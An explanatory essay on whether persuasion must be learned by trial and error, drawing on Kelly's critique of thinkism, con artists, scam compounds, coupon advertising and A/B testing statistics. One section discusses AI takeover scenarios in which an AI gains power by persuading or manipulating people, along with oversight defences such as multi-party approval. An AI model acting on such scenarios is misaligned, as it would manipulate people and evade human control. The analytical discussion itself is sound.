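# Does influencing people take trial and error, as physical science does?

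## The claim that thinking cannot replace experiments

Thinkism is Kevin Kelly's name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems without experiments or new data. Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, thinks the belief is false. Since 2008 he has argued against forecasts that a very intelligent machine would transform the world within days of its arrival, because the machine would still have to wait for experiments to finish. His examples come from biology and physics, which leaves open whether the argument also applies to persuasion, meaning any attempt to get people to believe, buy, vote for or do something. Advertisers, political campaigns and con artists all had to find out what works on people. If the only way to find out is to try things on people and watch most of the attempts fail, a newcomer to persuasion faces delays like those of a newcomer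 to biology. Most of that delay would disappear if a clever enough newcomer could work out the answer beforehand or look it up.

### Intelligence and work

Kelly posted the essay *Thinkism* on the blog The Technium on 29 September 2008. It criticized the Singularity, the forecast that a machine smarter than people will design a still smarter one, and so on, until technical problems are solved in quick succession. Kelly saw nothing in nature to rule out a machine as smart as a person, and thought one might well appear before 2045, but he rejected the speed at which the rest was supposed to follow. He quoted a story then current among believers, in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power in hours, solves protein design in a few more, emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later has the parts of a self-assembling nanomachine by courier.

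Kelly says the trouble with the story is "a confusion between intelligence and work". He argues that nobody could discover how a cell ages just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't yet contain the data needed to settle the question. He also argues that a machine could not come up with working fusion in a day by going over every past fission experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

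These examples involve somewhat different obstacles, which Kelly does not separate. The data on ageing do not exist, and nobody can collect the data on particles without an enormous machine. Experiments on living things are also slow. They take what The Technium essay calls calendar time, which means at least days and often months or years, because a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace and a faster thinker cannot speed it up. The differences matter for persuasion, because trying out a sales pitch takes no collider and plenty of data on human behaviour already exist. Slowness looks like the obstacle most likely to apply to persuasion, since people make up their minds at their own pace.

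Kelly argued in 2008 that simulations cannot remove the need for slow experiments, because someone must still check them against the real thing, at the real thing's pace. *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay by Kelly that *Wired* published on 25 April 2017, adds that a simulation runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. Such simulations are useful for picking out promising lines of work, but a model of every molecule in a human body would run slower than the body does. Kelly called thinkism a "fallacy" and listed it last among five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI, all of which he considered unsupported. He also argued that inventing a better mind takes data and trial and error as well as intelligence, so a machine could not create a smarter successor by thinking alone. He ended by granting that he could be wrong, and that the chance of some kind of Singularity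 was above zero.

Kelly grants in the 2008 essay that a very capable AI would speed up science and ask questions no human would ask. *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a shorter undated piece, describes intelligence as necessary but not sufficient. Kelly (2026) takes the same view in *Without a theory of intelligence*, where he credits much of scientific progress to new instruments such as the microscope, and expects that people will have to build artificial minds and experiment on them to understand intelligence at all.

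The argument is about empirical questions, which only observation can settle. It does not cover mathematics, where AI has proved famous conjectures by reasoning and computer checking.

### How much waiting can intelligence save?

*Think Twice*, a January 2013 reply to Kelly, concedes that science needs experiments, contrary to pure thinkism, but disputes how many it needs and how long they must take. It argues that a better mind learns more from less information, and might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. Its example is a portrait of Napoleon shrunk to six pixels by seven, about 168 bits of information, which half the people in one study still recognised. To save time, it suggests running each experiment faster, making it smaller, running many side by side, and choosing the useful ones first. One laboratory robot already ran 1,536 chemical tests at once.

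The second half of this is stronger than the first. People who recognise Napoleon in 42 pixels have seen him before, probably many times, so the 168 bits add only a little to what they already know. The example shows how little new data a mind with a lot of relevant experience may need. This is a weaker claim than Kelly's opponents want for biology, where there is little experience to draw on, but it could be quite a strong one for persuasion, where there is much more.

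The most careful recent version of Kelly's side puts numbers on the saving. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, treats intelligence as skill in choosing which hypothesis to test next. Suppose a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would pay off. An agent with intelligence β, a number between 0 and 1, picks the best of these with probability β and otherwise picks at random. Its chance of choosing well at any step is then

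β + (1 − β)*r*.

If one hypothesis in ten is good, an agent with intelligence β = 0.9 chooses a good one 91% of the time, compared with 19% for an agent with β = 0.1, so the first agent is about 4.8 times faster. This advantage grows as good hypotheses get rarer, but it never exceeds the ratio of the two intelligence levels, which is nine here. The more intelligent agent also still has to wait for each test to finish. In Luuk's simulations, an agent that always chose a good hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time to finish when tests were quick and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

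This result depends partly on the model's assumptions. Luuk assumes that a test takes the same time whoever runs it, which *Think Twice* denies, and the formula has agents choose one hypothesis per step when they might test a thousand at once. But the model does show that the number of tests an agent wastes and the time each test takes matter separately, and that intelligence reduces the number wasted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes the looser claim that extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in real-world domains, and this happens in Luuk's model once an agent wastes few tests.

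AI systems are not limited to thinking, since they already choose and run some laboratory experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) covers several such systems, including Eve, which could select chemical compounds and the conditions for testing them, and Coscientist, which planned chemical syntheses and wrote the code to control the robots. All such systems are still narrow in the kinds of experiment they can perform. Experiments also still take time, though machines can increasingly run them without a human at the bench.

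Luuk makes an exception for purely digital domains, where a test can finish at the speed of a computer. Persuasion doesn't fit neatly into either the digital or the physical category, because a machine can write and send a message in a moment, but the test is of how a person responds, and that person may click at once, think it over for a week, or never open the message.

### Why persuasion matters to the dispute

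In the takeover story that Kelly quoted, the AI owns no laboratory and gets strangers at a dozen firms to make its proteins by emailing them. One reply to Kelly is that, as in this story, a system with no laboratory and no money could still get people to act for it. *Think Twice* has a brief version, in which an AI gathers "physical and social capital" and uses it for research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) has a fuller one, in which an AI would depend on human industry for its energy and hardware but could still gain great influence through superhuman persuasion, especially where a few people hold most of the power. The idea is common enough that Maciej Cegłowski, arguing against it in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), included manipulating humans in a two-line summary of what such a machine would supposedly do.

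An AI that persuaded scientists to help it would still have to wait for their cell cultures to grow. But persuasion could remove the other barrier, the lack of equipment, funds and permission. An AI that wanted power more than knowledge might not need cells or colliders, in which case Kelly's examples would not apply to it.

The counter-reply is that people learn to influence others by failing on real people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult talking a child into something against the child's interest. But the adult was once a child, and has usually spent years around children finding out what they fall for. The comparison leaves open how much of the adult's advantage comes from intelligence and how much from practice, and the dispute depends on the answer.

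Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to stating the counter-reply in general form. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will probably have to interact with people and organisations, or even experiment on them, to add to social-scientific knowledge. They see hard limits on how fast AI can learn this way, because of the social harms of such experiments. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. Both improved through repeated attempts, but AlphaZero took a few hours and the cars took over two decades, because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

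This argument works well for cars and for its examples of social knowledge, which range from drug testing to economic policy. It applies less obviously to persuasion. A failed economic policy publicly hurts a great many people, whereas a failed advertisement hurts hardly anyone, and most of those who saw it forget it. If the harm from mistakes is what slows learning, then the counter-reply depends on how much a mistake harms the persuader, which surely differs between a leaflet and an attempt to corrupt a general.

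According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, studies have shown that training a model on whether it convinced the user can make it more persuasive. This fits the view that influence comes from practice, but it doesn't show that practice is necessary, because a model might also become persuasive in other ways.

Luuk answers the persuasion reply differently, arguing that even a machine that could talk one person into anything would gain little if important actions need several people to approve them through separate channels. This argument concerns how organisations guard their decisions, so it would hold whether or not persuasion needs practice.

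### The trial-and-error loop

A persuader practicing by trial and error varies a message, exposes people to it, measures their response, selects the versions that work best, and repeats the process.

Suppose a charity wants a better fundraising letter. It writes two versions, one opening with a single family's story and the other with the number of families in need (vary). It posts each to 1,000 people on its mailing list (expose) and counts how many in each group give money over the next six weeks (measure). It keeps the letter that did better (select) and tests it against a new rival in the next appeal (repeat). The charity may learn little from any single round, but the gains add up over many rounds because each starts from the best letter so far.

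The counts are a fair comparison only if the two groups were alike to begin with. If the charity sent the family story to its longest-standing supporters and the figures to strangers, the story would probably win whatever its merits. Randomisation avoids this by using a coin toss or a computer to decide who gets which letter. Chance then spreads the generous, the rich and the recently bereaved about evenly across both groups, and does the same for traits the charity never thought to record. A test that assigns people this way is a randomised experiment. The online version, usually run on users who do not know about it, is called an A/B test.

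The charity also needs to know how many people would have given with no letter at all, so it picks another 1,000 names at random and sends them nothing. These people are the comparison group. Suppose 4% of them give during the six weeks, against 5% of those who got the figures and 6.5% of those who got the story. The persuasive effect of a message is the difference in outcome between the people who received it and the comparison group, so here it is 1 percentage point for the figures and 2.5 for the story. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, which is not the same as a percentage change. The story brought in 1.5 percentage points more givers than the figures did, which is also 30% more givers, and a fundraiser who wants the result to look large will quote the 30%. The result is still uncertain, because with groups this small, two equally good letters would differ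 by at least 1.5 percentage points through luck about 15% of the time.

Many people learn by trial and error without running formal experiments. A door-to-door seller who drops an opening line after a street with few sales is varying, measuring and selecting, but has no comparison group and no good way to tell whether the line was weak or the people on that street were unlikely to buy. Randomisation makes each round more informative, but people were learning by trial and error long before it was introduced.

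How long a round takes depends on what the persuader wants to measure. The charity has its answer in six weeks if it wants gifts, but may wait decades if it wants people to leave it money in their wills. The size of the request matters too, because a persuader who practises on small requests may learn little about large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise one set of tests of AI persuasion for asking people only to say whether they believed a claim or to make a small sacrifice, such as giving up a £20 bonus to charity.

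Whether Kelly's argument applies to people depends first on whether persuaders need trial and error, or can rely instead on prediction or the record of other people's attempts. Even if they need it, it would slow them little if each round took few resources, they learned from it quickly, and the people involved didn't notice. But the takeover stories depend on persuading particular people who hold power, while the charity's method needs thousands of recipients and works even if nearly all of them throw the letter away. It is not clear that anyone can use that method on a head of government.

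## How con artists and mail-order advertisers learned what works

Con artists and sellers were good at persuasion long before anyone ran a randomised experiment. A craft can improve without science if the people in it make many attempts, find out quickly and clearly whether each one worked, copy those who do well, and leave when they do badly. They don't need to know why a method works. Bad methods disappear because the people who use them run out of money, and good ones spread because beginners copy the people who make money.

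Fraud meets these conditions better than most trades do. The target, or mark, either hands over the money or keeps it, and the swindler usually knows which within days or weeks. Physicians who bled feverish patients could believe in the treatment for their whole careers because most fevers pass anyway. A swindler whose marks all keep their money will find it hard to stay so confident. The blog Farnam Street, summarising the writer Maria Konnikova's work on con artists, attributes their skill to practice under constant feedback.

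### How sales methods survive

The psychologist Robert Cialdini had run experiments on persuasion, mostly on college students, but could not tell from them how much each effect mattered outside the laboratory. So for nearly three years, he writes in *Influence*, he studied people who make a living by getting others to say yes. He trusted sellers as a source because those who can't get a yes soon drop out. He often answered advertisements for sales trainees under a false identity and let the firms teach him. He also read the sales manuals that pass methods from one generation of sellers to the next.

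Rhoads and Cialdini argue in *The Business of Influence* that sellers whose methods work stay in business and teach those methods to trainees. Trainees don't learn the methods that fail, because sellers either drop them or go out of business. Effective methods accumulate over many sellers and years, so an observer who finds the same method in several unrelated trades has some reason to think it works.

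In one of their examples, a Boy Scout asked Cialdini to buy circus tickets at $5 each and, when he refused, offered him chocolate bars at $1 each. Cialdini bought two, though he doesn't like chocolate, and then tested the scout's pitch. When researchers stopped people on a pavement in Tempe, Arizona, and asked them to accompany a group of juvenile delinquents on a day trip to the zoo, 17% agreed. Other people first heard a much larger request, to give two hours a week of counselling for at least two years. All of them refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip, a large effect that the scout, or whoever taught him, had found without a laboratory.

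This is good evidence that sellers discover real effects, but weaker evidence that any given method they use works. A firm may do well because its product is cheap and still teach its trainees a useless pitch. Which pitches survive also depends on the seller's income, so one that wins a sale but loses the customer for good can last as long as new customers keep coming. The argument also depends on failing sellers being able to tell which of their procedures was at fault.

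Cialdini's *Influence* opens with the story of a friend who could not sell some turquoise at her jewellery shop in Arizona, even at the peak of the tourist season. She moved it to a more central display and told her staff to push it, but neither helped. Before leaving on a buying trip, she wrote a note to halve the price, but her head saleswoman misread "½" as "2" and doubled it. When the owner returned a few days later, every piece had sold. Cialdini concludes that tourists who knew little about turquoise took the high price as a sign of quality. He may well be right, but it happened only once, and the pieces would also have sold out if a few keen buyers had happened to arrive that week. The owner would have learned more by doubling the price of half the pieces, chosen at random.

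### Practice in the big store

David Maurer, a linguist at the University of Louisville, specialized in slang, and his study of con men's language grew into an account of their whole culture (Bookforum). *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940) describes the American confidence men of the early twentieth century. Nearly all their large frauds used a "big store", a fake betting house in which everyone but the mark, or victim, was acting. It had betting windows, chalkboards for race results, a ticker-tape machine and a cast of up to several dozen, all working for a percentage of the takings (Salon, 1999). A roper found the mark and brought him in, and an inside man kept him under control until the fraud ended, days or weeks later. Maurer compared these frauds to "carefully rehearsed plays" (quoted in biblio-excerptise, a collection of reading notes).

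Fixed roles probably helped people learn. A beginner playing a background gambler could watch the inside man handle one mark after another, while having only a small part to get wrong. Because the inside man didn't also have to find the marks, he got far more practice at the hardest part. And since each performance followed the same plan, the cast had some chance of noticing the effect of changing it. Not everyone who tried to become a con man succeeded. CrimeReads' *David Maurer the Dean of Criminal Language* quotes a 1950 letter in which the critic Edmund Wilson recommends Maurer's stories about pickpockets who tried and failed.

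Con men could keep practising only if their earlier victims didn't get them sent to prison. They bribed the local police, who insisted in return that the con men leave local citizens alone. Their victims had usually agreed to cheat the betting house, so they could hardly complain to the police.

The sociologist Erving Goffman (1952), in *On Cooling the Mark Out*, describes how some marks complained anyway, which gave the operators a bad name with future marks and with police they had not yet bribed. As a further precaution, one operator, the cooler, sometimes stayed behind to console the mark. Goffman thinks the lost money explains only part of a mark's anger. The mark had believed he was a shrewd businessman and had just learned he was not, so the cooler tried to give him a way to see the loss that he could accept. Goffman finds that restaurant hostesses do the same job when they soothe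 offended diners, as do the complaint departments of large stores. These businesses need coolers more than con men do, because they have to stay where their customers can find them.

Cooling, or consoling the mark after robbing him, made each attempt less dangerous, so a gang could make more of them. Con men shared their takings with the police and spent a member's time on cooling, so an angry mark must have been quite a serious threat. Persuaders who cannot bribe the police, console their victims or run away will get less practice.

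### Scam compounds

The big store has much larger successors. Reuters' *Scammers' abandoned Cambodia compound exposes brutality and banality of fraud* (2026) describes rooms in the border town of O'Smach that fraudsters had fitted out as Singaporean and Australian police offices and a Vietnamese bank. Scripts for love scams and for impersonating police lay nearby. Wu's *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (2026) reports on a military tour of the roughly 197-acre O'Smach Resort complex. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) reports that Americans lose an estimated $10 billion a year to such operations in South-East Asia.

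Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, give the most detailed account of how the staff learn. They interviewed 145 insiders about romance-baiting, in which an operator spends weeks or months winning someone's trust and then steers them towards a fake investment. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust. The other 13% were upper management, who took the money, laundered it and ran the operation. Low-level workers always had to hand a target over before the last stage, because a clumsy ending could waste weeks of work, so beginners practised on the earlier stages, where a mistake wasted less.

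New workers need no experience because they get training and detailed playbooks. One Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting from scripted dialogues, but also being taught at length how to manage a target emotionally. Team leaders and managers refine the scripts. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT at work every day, and managers in some operations circulate libraries of prompts that have worked well.

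A con man who retired took most of his skill with him, whereas a script stays behind when a worker escapes. Under forced labour, workers who do badly cannot leave the trade, so failing scripts and companies have to drop out instead. This may make learning faster, because a manager can replace a failing script for a whole floor of workers at once. It may also lose information, because workers who face violence for missing their quotas have good reason to hide failures.

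Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, collected 42 of the manuals from public channels on the messaging app Telegram and analysed 26, stopping when further ones added nothing new. Some were three pages long and others more than 200. Several read like a mentor's advice and included warnings about common pitfalls. No two shared any passage word for word, but they followed a similar order, and nearly all those covering the whole fraud listed the same five personal details for staff to collect. The writers may have learned from one another, or they may have arrived at the same methods separately through practice.

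Asyalı and colleagues found no evidence of systematic updates, which seems to conflict with the insiders' reports of managers refining scripts. But leaked copies are weak evidence of what a syndicate keeps for itself. A manual also doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Reuters' *A scammer's guide* describes two handbooks, one of which calls the targets "clients" and the theft a "sale", but its reporters could not establish that anyone had used either in a fraud.

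Organisations also take their methods with them when they expand. Humanity Research Consultancy's *The Scam Compounds Brief Special Issue* maps the spread of Chinese-speaking syndicates across 45 countries between 2010 and 2026. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) calls the basic methods of romance, investment and impersonation scams "as old as crime itself", and says new variations appear all the time. A new scam centre can therefore start with methods already improved through other people's failures, and needs new trials mainly for the variations.

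### Why some fraud letters look foolish

A method that looks like a mistake may survive because it makes money. Emails offering a share of a West African fortune have been a joke for years, yet their senders keep naming the same countries. In one catalogue of such emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named another West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why people who lie about everything else don't lie about the country too.

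His answer starts from costs. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but every reply begins a correspondence that takes up the sender's time. Many of those who reply will see through the story later and pay nothing. Herley calls them false positives, because the sender pursued them as victims and they turned out not to be. Suppose a fraction *d* of people would pay if pursued, each payer brings a net gain *G*, and each wasted pursuit costs *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

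*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only if the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of each wasted pursuit. Herley guesses that only one person in 10,000, or perhaps far fewer, would fall for this fraud, so the sender has to be very selective. The sender can't tell in advance who is gullible, but a ridiculous story makes people sort themselves. Anyone who has seen the email before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative drops out before the sender spends anything on pursuing them.

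Some invented figures show how this can pay. A plausible letter brings 1,000 replies, and 20 of those people eventually send $800 each. A ridiculous letter brings 50 replies, and 10 of those people send $800 each. If each correspondence costs $20 in effort, the plausible letter brings in $16,000 but costs $20,000, a loss of $4,000. The ridiculous letter brings in $8,000 and costs $1,000, a profit of $7,000 from half as many victims.

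The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish that this is why the letters look as they do. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley counts the emails people send and has no data on which ones succeed. The first such swindlers were presumably Nigerian, and their friends and relatives may simply have copied them. A Nigerian gang would also find it harder to supply documents or accomplices from Romania. Most of the ridiculous letters may even come from beginners who earn nothing, while a few swindlers with more skill tell other stories and do better. Both explanations fit a trade whose methods spread by copying and survival. Choosing between them would require knowing how much money each kind of letter brought in.

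### Copying the lucky

The swindlers may not know either. Herley argues that they can find out how common victims are, and how much money each brings in, only by trial and error, and that competitors have no reason to share their records. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $20. A swindler who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a victim. After 500 failures, he has no good way to tell whether the method is bad or he has been unlucky. To learn to pick out likely victims, he might need hundreds of past victims as examples, and these are hardest to get where victims are rare.

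Luck misleads people even when success is much more common. Imagine 100 equally skilled swindlers who each make ten attempts, with a 20% chance of success each time. They will average two successes, but by luck alone about three of them will succeed five times or more, and about 11 will not succeed at all. Some of the 11 will quit. Apprentices will copy the three's patter, their suits and the time of day at which they approach a mark, though none of these made any difference. In their next ten attempts, the three can expect two successes each, like everyone else.

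Copying the winners still helps if some methods really are better. Suppose ten of the 100 use a method that works 30% of the time. About 15% of them will reach five successes, compared with 3.3% of the rest, so the stars will include one or two users of the better method and about three users of the ordinary one. An apprentice who copies a star has roughly a one in three chance of learning the better method, compared with one in ten from copying somebody at random. If each generation copies the stars of the last, the better method's share rises on average from 10% to about 34%, then 70%, then 91%.

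So swindlers as a group learn what works, even though most of the first apprentices copied someone who was merely lucky. This probably overstates how well they learn, because it assumes that apprentices know everyone's true record and can tell which part of a successful swindler's behaviour to copy. Many swindlers lie, so their true records are hard to know. Even on those assumptions, learning is slow, since one improvement takes three generations.

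Comparing two methods directly would not take generations, but it would take far more attempts than one swindler makes. Someone would have to record about 290 attempts with each method, including the failures, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 20% and 30% by the usual statistical standard. A compound with hundreds of staff could collect these records much sooner than a lone swindler. A library of prompts that went well would not be enough, because it leaves out how often the same prompts went badly.

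### Keyed coupons

Mail-order advertisers found a way to keep such records, which the American copywriter Claude Hopkins championed in *Scientific Advertising* (1923). An advertisement carried a coupon for the reader to cut out and post, and the coupon had a key, a small code that identified the advertisement. A clerk could sort the coupons by key, count the replies to each advertisement, and later the sales, and work out what each reply or sale had cost. John Caples, whose *Tested Advertising Methods* appeared in 1932, used replies to compare headlines.

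Suppose a firm pays $500 to put an advertisement in front of 100,000 readers and gets 200 coupons back. A second advertisement costs the same, reaches as many readers and brings in 300. It beats the first by three to two, the same advantage the better swindling method has over the worse. Ten attempts with each swindling method could not reliably reveal that advantage, but two equally good advertisements would differ by at least 100 replies less than once in 100,000 tries. The firm also knows that each reply cost $2.50 with the first advertisement and $1.67 with the second. It doesn't have to trust a copywriter's forecast, and it has exact results for the losing advertisement as well as the winner.

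Print also separates the message from the person delivering it. An apprentice who copies a successful con man cannot easily tell whether the pitch or the man's charm persuades people, whereas every reader of an advertisement sees the same words. If two advertisements differ only in the headline, the headline is a likely cause of any difference in replies.

Counting responses can show that an obvious assumption is wrong. Cialdini mentions a tyre company that found that mailed coupons which offered no discount, because of a printing error, drew just as many customers as the correct ones. Rhoads and Cialdini report that a charity for disabled American veterans raised its response rate from 18% to 35% by enclosing a few cents' worth of personalised address labels as a gift.

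If one advertisement ran in June and another in July, or the two ran in different magazines, the weather, the news or the readership could explain part of the difference in how many coupons came back. Some newspapers later printed two versions of an advertisement in alternate copies of the same edition, which comes close to the random assignment that websites now use.

Advertisers also couldn't tell from a coupon what its sender would have done otherwise. Some people who ordered by post would have bought the same thing in a shop, or answered next month's advertisement. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a survey experiment that shows how misleading a count can be without a comparison group. When researchers promised people $50 for completing a questionnaire, 23% complied, but so did 21% of those offered nothing. Enclosing a $5 cheque in advance raised compliance to 52%. A firm that tried only the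 $50 offer and counted the returned forms would have credited the money with nearly all of them.

The number of coupons was also only a stand-in for profit. An advertisement that offers a free sample may attract thousands of people who want only the sample. In the earlier example, the plausible fraud letter beats the ridiculous one by 20 to one if we count only replies. Mail-order firms could avoid the mistake of judging by replies if they followed each key through to the sale, but even then they had to wait to learn whether the customer would order again.

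Coupons showed advertisers which advertisement won but not why, so they could not be sure what to carry over to the next product. Rhoads and Cialdini joke about a frozen-food executive who, on hearing that an advertising agency has successfully sold spinach, asks, "Whole leaf or chopped?" They think the underlying principles of influence are universal, but a study they describe of Citibank branches in four countries suggests some limits. American employees felt most obliged to help a colleague who had done them a favour, while Germans were guided more by the organisation's rules. An appeal that wins in one place may therefore need testing again in another. Testing could also be slow, because an advertiser who waited for the coupons from one issue of a monthly magazine before writing for the next could run at most a dozen tests a year.

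## How online A/B tests work, what they cost and how fast they teach

In an online A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page at the same time, picks at random who sees which, and records each click as it happens. This largely avoids two problems that mail-order firms had. They had to wait weeks for readers to mail back coupons, and often could not be sure that two advertisements had reached similar readers. Firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft run thousands or tens of thousands of A/B tests a year. If persuaders have to learn by trial and error, this is probably the fastest way they have found to do it.

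### One test from start to finish

In 2012 an employee working on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, suggested adding the first line of an advertisement's text to its headline. In *Introduction and Motivation*, the first chapter of their book on online experiments, Kohavi, Tang and Xu report that the idea went untried for more than six months, among hundreds of others, because nobody thought it important. Then a developer saw that it would be easy to code and tried it on real users.

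Experimenters first choose an outcome to measure. Bing weighs revenue against signs that users are content, such as how often they come back, because a team judged on revenue alone could cover the page with ads. Software then splits the users at random. It usually puts each user's identification number through a scrambling function, which assigns groups as if by coin toss but always puts the same user in the same group, so someone who returns on Thursday sees the version they saw on Monday. The site records what everyone does, and the experimenters compare the two groups and give the better version to all users.

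Within hours, the headline test set off an automatic alarm because users who saw the long headlines were bringing in so much money that it looked like a bug, such as double billing. But the increase was real, and it held when Microsoft repeated the test. The long headlines raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significantly hurting the other measures.

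This story partly supports Kelly. The people ranking Bing's ideas knew the product well and still badly misjudged this one, so thinking was a poor substitute for the experiment. But the experiment produced strong evidence within hours, so having to run it caused little delay.

### Most ideas fail

Such large successes are rare. Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple change that helps this much turns up once every few years. Only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. At Bing and Google, where earlier testing had already found many of the easy gains, the figure for some measures was 10–20%. After five years of running tests, one manager at Quicken Loans could guess the result about 33% of the time. Kohavi, Tang and Xu conclude that people are poor at judging the value of ideas.

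The hit rate is only a rough guide to how well people predict which ideas will work. Teams have usually dropped the ideas they think hopeless before testing, which raises the rate, and a test with too few users can miss a small improvement, which lowers it. The rate still suggests how much testing a perfect judge of ideas would save. Someone who always picked a good idea would need a third as many tests if one idea in three works, and a tenth as many if one in ten does. That saving would be useful but not revolutionary, though a cleverer persuader might also think of better ideas to test.

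Some apparent winners are also just lucky. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 really help and 900 do nothing. A test with the usual settings will detect about 80 of the good ideas but also pass about 22 of the useless ones, so more than a fifth of the winners are useless. Testing the winners again would leave about 64 good ideas and probably no more than one useless one. Bing's relevance team, several hundred people who aim to improve a single measure by 2% a year, therefore takes credit only for the gain an idea shows in a second test.

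*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) examined 67 past marketing tests from a large online shopping service. It estimates that if the firm had run each test twice, the two runs would have agreed on which version was better only 69% of the time, compared with 50% if each run were a coin toss. Most of the differences between versions were small, and it takes a very large number of people to tell a small difference from luck.

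### How many people a test needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a click, a common rule of thumb is

*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *n* is the number of people who see each variant, *p* is the starting rate and *d* is the difference the tester wants to detect, both written as fractions. This gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none.

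The 16 comes from these two percentages. Luck makes the gap between two groups vary with a standard deviation, or typical size, of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A real difference must be about 2.8 times this standard deviation for a test to detect it 80% of the time. Squaring 2.8 and doubling the result gives 15.7, which people round up to 16.

Suppose 2% of visitors click on a button and the site's owner hopes a new wording will raise this to 2.2%. Then *p* is 0.02, *d* is 0.002, and the test needs 78,400 people per variant. If the owner instead hopes to raise the purchase rate from 0.1% to 0.11%, also an improvement of a tenth, the test needs about 1.6 million people per variant because purchases are much rarer than clicks. Detecting a rise from 50% to 51% takes 40,000 people per variant. The charity that compared two letters, with 5% giving after one and 6.5% after the other, should have sent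 about 3,400 of each instead of 1,000.

Because the rule squares *d*, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. The same holds for outcomes measured in money. In slides from a talk, Kohavi (2014) gives the example of a shopping site that needs 100,000 users per variant to detect a 2% change in revenue. Bing wanted to detect a change of 0.1%, worth $2 million a year. That change is 20 times smaller, so detecting it takes 400 times as many users, or 40 million per variant.

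Testing therefore gets harder as a page improves. A firm that starts with a bad page can find large improvements with a few thousand visitors, but after making them, it needs far more visitors to find each of the small ones that remain. This slows progress but doesn't stop it. For example, Bing's advertising revenue grew by 15–25% a year, mostly through small improvements.

Reaching people to test on is often cheap. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, put the price of online display advertisements at $1 to $5 per thousand views. At those prices, with one view per person, the click test above would cost about $160 to $780, and the purchase test $3,200 to $16,000. A firm that tests changes to its own website doesn't have to buy views, but it needs engineers to build each version and enough visitors to fill both groups. A small firm may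 have to wait months for those visitors.

### Moving traffic during the test

A test also loses some business, because half the visitors see the worse version until the test ends. If the new wording in the click example is better, the 78,400 people who see the old wording will click about 157 fewer times than they would have with the new one.

A bandit algorithm reduces this loss by sending more visitors to the variant that is doing better while the test is running. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines wants to find the one that pays out the most without wasting many coins on the others.

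One common version keeps a range of plausible click rates for each variant. For each new visitor, it draws one rate at random from each range and shows the variant with the higher draw. At first the ranges are wide and overlap almost completely, so each variant gets about half the visitors. Suppose that after 1,000 visitors each, one variant has 20 clicks and the other has 30. The second will now get the higher draw for about 92% of new visitors. The rest still see the first, so it can recover if its poor start was bad luck.

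Bandits work best when the outcome arrives quickly. If customers take two weeks to decide on a purchase, the algorithm has no results to use for two weeks. A bandit also produces less data on the losing variant, because few people see it. And if weekend visitors click more on everything, a variant that gets most of the weekend traffic may look better than it is.

Facebook's owner, Meta, has a tool that automates this kind of choice. An advertiser submits several wordings, and the tool tests them to find the one that engages people most (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*). The advertiser doesn't have to know any statistics.

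### How long a round takes

A tester has to gather enough people and wait for them to respond. The table below gives rough figures for a website with 100,000 new visitors a day and a charity that posts all its letters at once, with two groups in each test. The changes are examples, and detecting a larger effect would require fewer people.

| Outcome | Change to detect | People per variant | Time for one round | Rounds a year, one after another |
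|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 2% to 2.2% | 78,400 | About 2 days | About 180 |
| Purchase | 0.1% to 0.11% | 1.6 million | About 32 days | About 11 |
| Donation by post | 5% to 5.5% | 30,400 | 6 weeks | 8 |
| Voting in an election | 50% to 51% | 40,000 | Until the election | Usually 1 or none |
| Belief still held after six months | 50% to 51% | 40,000 who answer a later survey | 6 months | 2 |

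Firms usually run click tests more slowly than this. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend a measure that produces results in one or two weeks, which would allow 26 to 52 rounds a year. Election campaigns can't wait for the votes, so they mostly test messages on quicker outcomes, such as survey answers.

Bing can run 10,000 tests a year because it runs many at the same time. This helps when the ideas are independent, as a colour and a headline might be, but less when one idea depends on the result of another. A persuader with a million people to test on can try a dozen messages in a week, but still has to wait for the results before improving on the best of them.

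Some decisions can't be A/B tested even once. Kohavi, Tang and Xu give the example of a merger. Two companies can't both merge and stay separate, so there is no way to compare the two outcomes.

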